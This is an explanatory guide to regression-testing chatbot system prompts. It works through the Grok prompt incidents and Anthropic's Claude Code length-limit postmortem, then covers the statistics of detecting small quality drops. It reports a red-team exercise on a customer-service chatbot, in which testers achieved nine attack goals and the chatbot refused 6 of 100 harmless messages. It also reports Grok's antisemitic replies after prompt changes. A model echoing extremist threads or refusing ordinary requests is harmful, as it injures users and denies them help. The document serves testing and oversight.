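> Two outside testers spent 30 hours testing the 3 March version of the chatbot. They could read the system prompt but not the filter logs. They made up to ten attempts at each of 40 goals, stopping at the first chatbot failure that a second person confirmed. They achieved nine goals, four of them after the fifth attempt. The chatbot also refused 6 of 100 harmless messages.

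If the testers had stopped after five attempts, they would have reported five successes instead of nine.

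## Prompt changes that failed after release: Grok and Claude Code

A red-team report describes one version of a system. The energy supplier's testers attacked the chatbot as it was on 3 March, so their findings may no longer hold if a developer adds a line to its prompt on 4 March. The AI companies xAI and Anthropic have published accounts of prompt changes that did damage in live products.

### An edit without review

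Grok, xAI's chatbot, also runs as a bot on the social network X, where it replies publicly to posts that mention it. On 14 May 2025, someone changed this bot's system prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Users who asked about unrelated topics, such as why business software is hard to replace, then got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

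In the statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's prompt review process. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they got around the review. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

### Old lines in a new release

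Less than two months later, Grok failed again, and this time xAI blamed a change to the code around the prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before the model receives its prompt, and the update added outdated instructions to the prompt. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

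To find the cause, xAI ran ablations on the added instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and "keep it engaging". The last two are probably harmless in a friendly conversation, but in a thread of extremist posts they led Grok to repeat the extremism. A developer who tested these lines only on neutral questions would have missed the problem.

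According to the full statement, reposted on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI tests the whole bot, including its system prompt, on a range of X personas before releasing changes. The statement doesn't say whether the July update went through these tests. Many teams would run their prompt tests only when someone edits the prompt file, so a change to the surrounding code wouldn't trigger them.

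The model responds to the text that the software sends, which can differ from the text that people approved. Suppose the energy supplier's code assembles the answer writer's prompt like this:

> Standing instructions, approved on 3 March
>
> Notice about winter payments, which the code adds from November to March
>
> "Match the customer's tone", left over from a trial last year
>
> Help articles and the customer's message

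A reviewer who opens the prompt file sees only the first part of the prompt. To catch the leftover line, the team can have its release software assemble complete prompts for a few typical cases, exactly as the live system would, and compare them with approved copies. The software stops the release if it finds an unexplained line. The team then runs its usual test cases on the assembled prompts. The live system should also store the full prompt with each reply, or at least a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if any character does.

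Publishing the prompts, one of xAI's remedies from May, didn't help in July. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. He recommended that xAI publish its prompts automatically instead of manually. That would be an improvement, but an automatic copy of the prompt files would still miss lines that code adds later.

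### Other explanations for the July failure

xAI had also changed its published prompt at almost the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the new version told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views that it could support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the Hitler posts to this change. xAI's statement doesn't mention it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave yet another explanation. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). The official statement had said that the fault was independent of the model.

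All three explanations could be partly true, because the same line can do little harm on one model and a lot on another. xAI could have separated the effects of the two prompt changes by running the same threads with neither change, with each one alone and with both. It published no figures from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the lines did serious harm only together.

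xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off. Those threads are excellent regression tests, since real users wrote them and they are known to have caused the failure. But the fault had already spread beyond the prompt. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes. A week after the incident, xAI had to change the prompt again.

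### Forty-one political questions

Reporters at The New York Times measured the effects of xAI's deliberate prompt changes by sending Grok 41 political questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The table combines details from The Decoder, heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* and a passage of the Times article in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

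| Prompt version | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | It associated the left with more violent incidents |
| First update after the Hitler posts | Answers moved clearly to the left |
| 11 July | More than half of the answers had moved to the right, and about a third to the left |

The answers that moved right mostly concerned government and the economy, and those that moved left mostly concerned social issues such as abortion. A version without these instructions, which xAI sells to businesses, gave much more neutral answers. This supports the view that the prompts caused the slant.

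The method takes little work, and any team that keeps its old prompts can copy it. It isolates the effect of the wording as long as the model stays the same, though the secondary accounts don't give the model version the reporters used. If the reporters took the prompts from xAI's published history, as seems likely, their test didn't include the lines that the code added on 7 July. Survey questions also don't come with a thread of hostile posts, so they probably wouldn't have triggered the same behaviour.

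For regression testing, the most useful result is that the answers moved in both directions. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the average score could stay almost the same even though 36 of the 41 answers had changed. The split alone is weak evidence of an overall shift, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the study examined thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025), so the reporters presumably asked each question many times.

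### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's failure was much harder to detect. Claude Code is a programming assistant that works on its own for long stretches, making "tool calls" to read files, edit them and run programs. The model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so before its release Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to at most 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

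Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. It released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. By then users had been complaining about Claude Code for weeks, and Anthropic was investigating. As part of the investigation, engineers ran line-by-line ablations of the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April (Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

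Anthropic doesn't explain how the limit did harm, but it says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. A model that works through a problem in writing may do worse when it has to keep its notes to 25 words. Anthropic also says the limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have been harmless in an older prompt.

The published evidence is thin. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the margin of error or the starting score, or say whether "3%" means percentage points. It also doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and running more makes it more likely that one would show a drop by chance. But two models dropped on the same evaluation, which is harder to dismiss. Removing the line also had almost no downside, so reverting it on this evidence was sensible.

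The prompt can't explain most of the complaints, because it was live for only four days. The same postmortem describes two earlier faults:

| Change | Live in 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code responded faster but seemed less intelligent to users |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an hour's idle time | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model forgot why it was doing things |
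| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell slightly |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change slightly reduced intelligence, but the company judged the extra speed worth it. The second was an ordinary programming bug that human reviewers, automated checks and staff who used the product every day all missed. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Because each fault affected different users at different times, the complaints suggested a general decline.

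InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who said that some brevity instructions remained after the announced revert, and who wrote a script to counteract five of the model's bad habits. InfoQ takes the better results with the script as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. That reading is generous because the same user changed five things at once and judged the outcome.

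Anthropic announced several new controls:

- a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt
- continued line-by-line ablations
- new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit
- guidance to restrict a change meant for one model to that model
- a waiting period, broader evaluations and a gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence
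- more staff using exactly the same version as the public

The fourth would have limited the damage in April, because Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7 but it also affected two older models.

### Why a small drop is easy to miss

Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 70 percent of coding tasks and the new one on 67 percent. A developer wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and that catches a real drop of this size 80 percent of the time. The standard formula for the number of independent runs per version is

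n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Here the result is 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 runs per version. If each task takes ten minutes, the 7,500 runs use 1,250 hours of computing. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for AI agents, has a version of the formula that looks only for drops and ignores improvements. That reduces the number to about 2,960.

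The size of the drop affects the number of runs needed most, because the formula squares it. If Anthropic's 3 percent was a relative decline, from 70 to 67.9 percent, a test would need about 7,600 runs per version to detect it.

With only 200 runs per version, the test would detect the three-point drop about 10 percent of the time. The worse prompt would score at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. Weeks of testing could therefore show no regressions despite a real loss of this size, unless the tests were very large.

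### Running both versions on the same tasks

Developers can get more out of the same number of runs by giving both prompts the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Some tasks are easy for both prompts and some are too hard for both, and this variation has nothing to do with the edit. Here is what 1,000 tasks might look like:

| | New prompt succeeds | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
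| Old prompt succeeds | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Old prompt fails | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Only the 210 tasks on which the prompts differ help to decide between them. If the edit made no difference, about half of these should favor each prompt. The test statistic is

z = (120 − 90) / √(120 + 90) = 2.07,

which is just over the usual threshold of 1.96. A comparison of the two totals as if they came from different tasks would give 1.44, which is not significant.

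These numbers follow a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The variance of the difference between two models on one task is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, or 0.21 when p is 70 percent. At that variance, a team needs about 1,830 tasks per version instead of 3,750. Two versions of one prompt may agree more often than two different models do, which would make the saving larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this kind of gain "free" because it requires no extra runs. One of Miller's worked examples gives a reduction in variance of a third, but the paper's formula gives half.

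Repeating each task reduces the noise further. Wang separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task, and finds that variation between runs is typically larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

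Repeating tasks reduces the number of tasks a team needs, but it doesn't necessarily save money. Suppose that 0.03 of the variance of 0.21 comes from real differences between tasks and 0.18 from run-to-run noise. Running each task five times reduces the noise to 0.036, so the team needs only about 575 tasks. But that takes 2,875 runs per version, compared with 1,830 if every task were new. It is therefore better to add new tasks than to repeat existing ones, unless the team has too few.

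Miller advises developers not to lower the temperature during testing to make results vary less, unless the product will also run at the lower temperature. A team that tests at a different temperature is testing a different system from the one its customers use.

Another mistake is to count closely related cases as independent. If the energy supplier's team has a model write ten versions of each of 50 messages, it doesn't have 500 independent tests. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the margin of error on one reading benchmark. Generated regression suites such as PromptPex's are prone to the same problem because several tests come from each rule. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the true errors are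 about 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

The same paper compares a system with itself, a simple check that any team can use. If the energy supplier's team runs the old prompt twice and its test often reports a regression, the test is faulty.

### What should count as a regression

With a language model, the same prompt can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a new failure doesn't necessarily mean that someone broke something, though it usually does in ordinary software. The open research problems that De Martino and colleagues list include how to define a regression under these conditions and how much variation a team should accept.

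*AgentAssay* proposes that a drop count as a regression only if it is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum that the team sets beforehand. The second condition keeps a team with a very large test from flagging a drop of a tenth of a point. But if the true drop is exactly the minimum, the measured drop will be smaller about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such regressions no matter how many runs the team does. A team that can't accept a three-point drop should therefore set the minimum below three points.

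The opposite mistake is to treat "no significant drop" as "no drop". If two prompts tie on 200 shared tasks, the 95 percent interval for the difference still runs from about −6 to +6 points. The team can instead decide on the largest loss it could accept and release the new prompt only if the interval rules out a larger one. This requires many more tasks, but it means the team must have evidence that the new prompt is not unacceptably worse before releasing it.

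A single average can also hide a serious regression. Suppose 2 percent of the energy supplier's messages report emergencies, and the new prompt handles only half of these correctly, while the old one handled nearly all of them. The overall score falls by only about one percentage point. *CASPER* (2026), which introduces an automated method for choosing regression tests, supports an earlier proposal to look for regressions in "slices", groups of related cases on which the model should do about equally well. The problem is obvious in a slice of emergency messages, but each slice contains few cases. If the team tests 20 slices separately at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The team could apply a strict rule to the few slices where failures are dangerous and treat a drop in any other slice as a reason to run more tests.

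Statistical tests can't determine which changes are acceptable. Anthropic wanted shorter responses, so a test that compared new outputs with old ones would have flagged almost every output. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, it measured the loss in quality correctly but later found it had overestimated how much users valued speed.

### Releasing a prompt and taking it back

Version control software records every change to a file, with its author and date, and can restore any earlier version. Most developers use it for code and can easily use it for prompts, but they need to record more than the prompt's wording. De Martino and colleagues also list the model and its version, the examples and other context, the output format, the evaluation criteria and known limitations. With this record, a developer can find out what changed when results get worse.

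Before release, a second person reviews the change, the reason for it and the test results. The reviewer should see the difference between the old and new assembled prompts, because comparing two files would not have shown Grok's added lines. The May incident also shows that requiring review isn't enough if an employee can bypass it. The live system should reject any prompt without a recorded approval from someone other than its author.

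Reviewers and testers have more reason to be strict when a prompt is also a safeguard. In its framework for severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, xAI (2026) lists system prompts among the ways it makes its models refuse harmful requests. It names four events that may lead to a new evaluation, including a model update and a serious incident. None is specifically a change to the system prompt, though one is broad enough to cover it.

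In a gradual release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users first and compares their results with everyone else's over the same days. This works well for large faults. If the energy supplier gets 2,000 messages a day and sends 5 percent of them to the new prompt, it collects 100 results a day from the new prompt and 1,900 from the old one. It would need about 50 results from the new prompt, or half a day, to detect a fall from 70 to 50 percent. Detecting a fall to 67 percent would take about 2,000, or nearly three weeks. So a small service can't rely on a gradual release to find a fault like Claude Code's quickly.

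The team could get the benefit of pairing by running both prompts on the same live messages and sending customers only the old prompt's replies. This doubles the number of model calls, and it's harder with an agent that edits files, because each version needs its own copy of them. It also doesn't measure how customers would react to the new replies.

Some measurements don't need a judge. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. A team could track how often its agent reads a file before editing it and investigate when the figure changes, even if test scores stay the same.

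The quickest repair for a faulty release is usually a rollback, which means restoring the previous version. xAI noticed Grok's replies on the morning of 8 July and began looking for the responsible lines, but according to *Groks instructies* it didn't switch the bot off until 3:13 p.m. Grok kept posting for at least three hours during the investigation. A team can roll back before it knows the cause of a fault, provided it has saved the prompt, code, settings and model version together as one release. Restoring only the prompt file would not have removed Grok's old instructions, because the code would have added them again.
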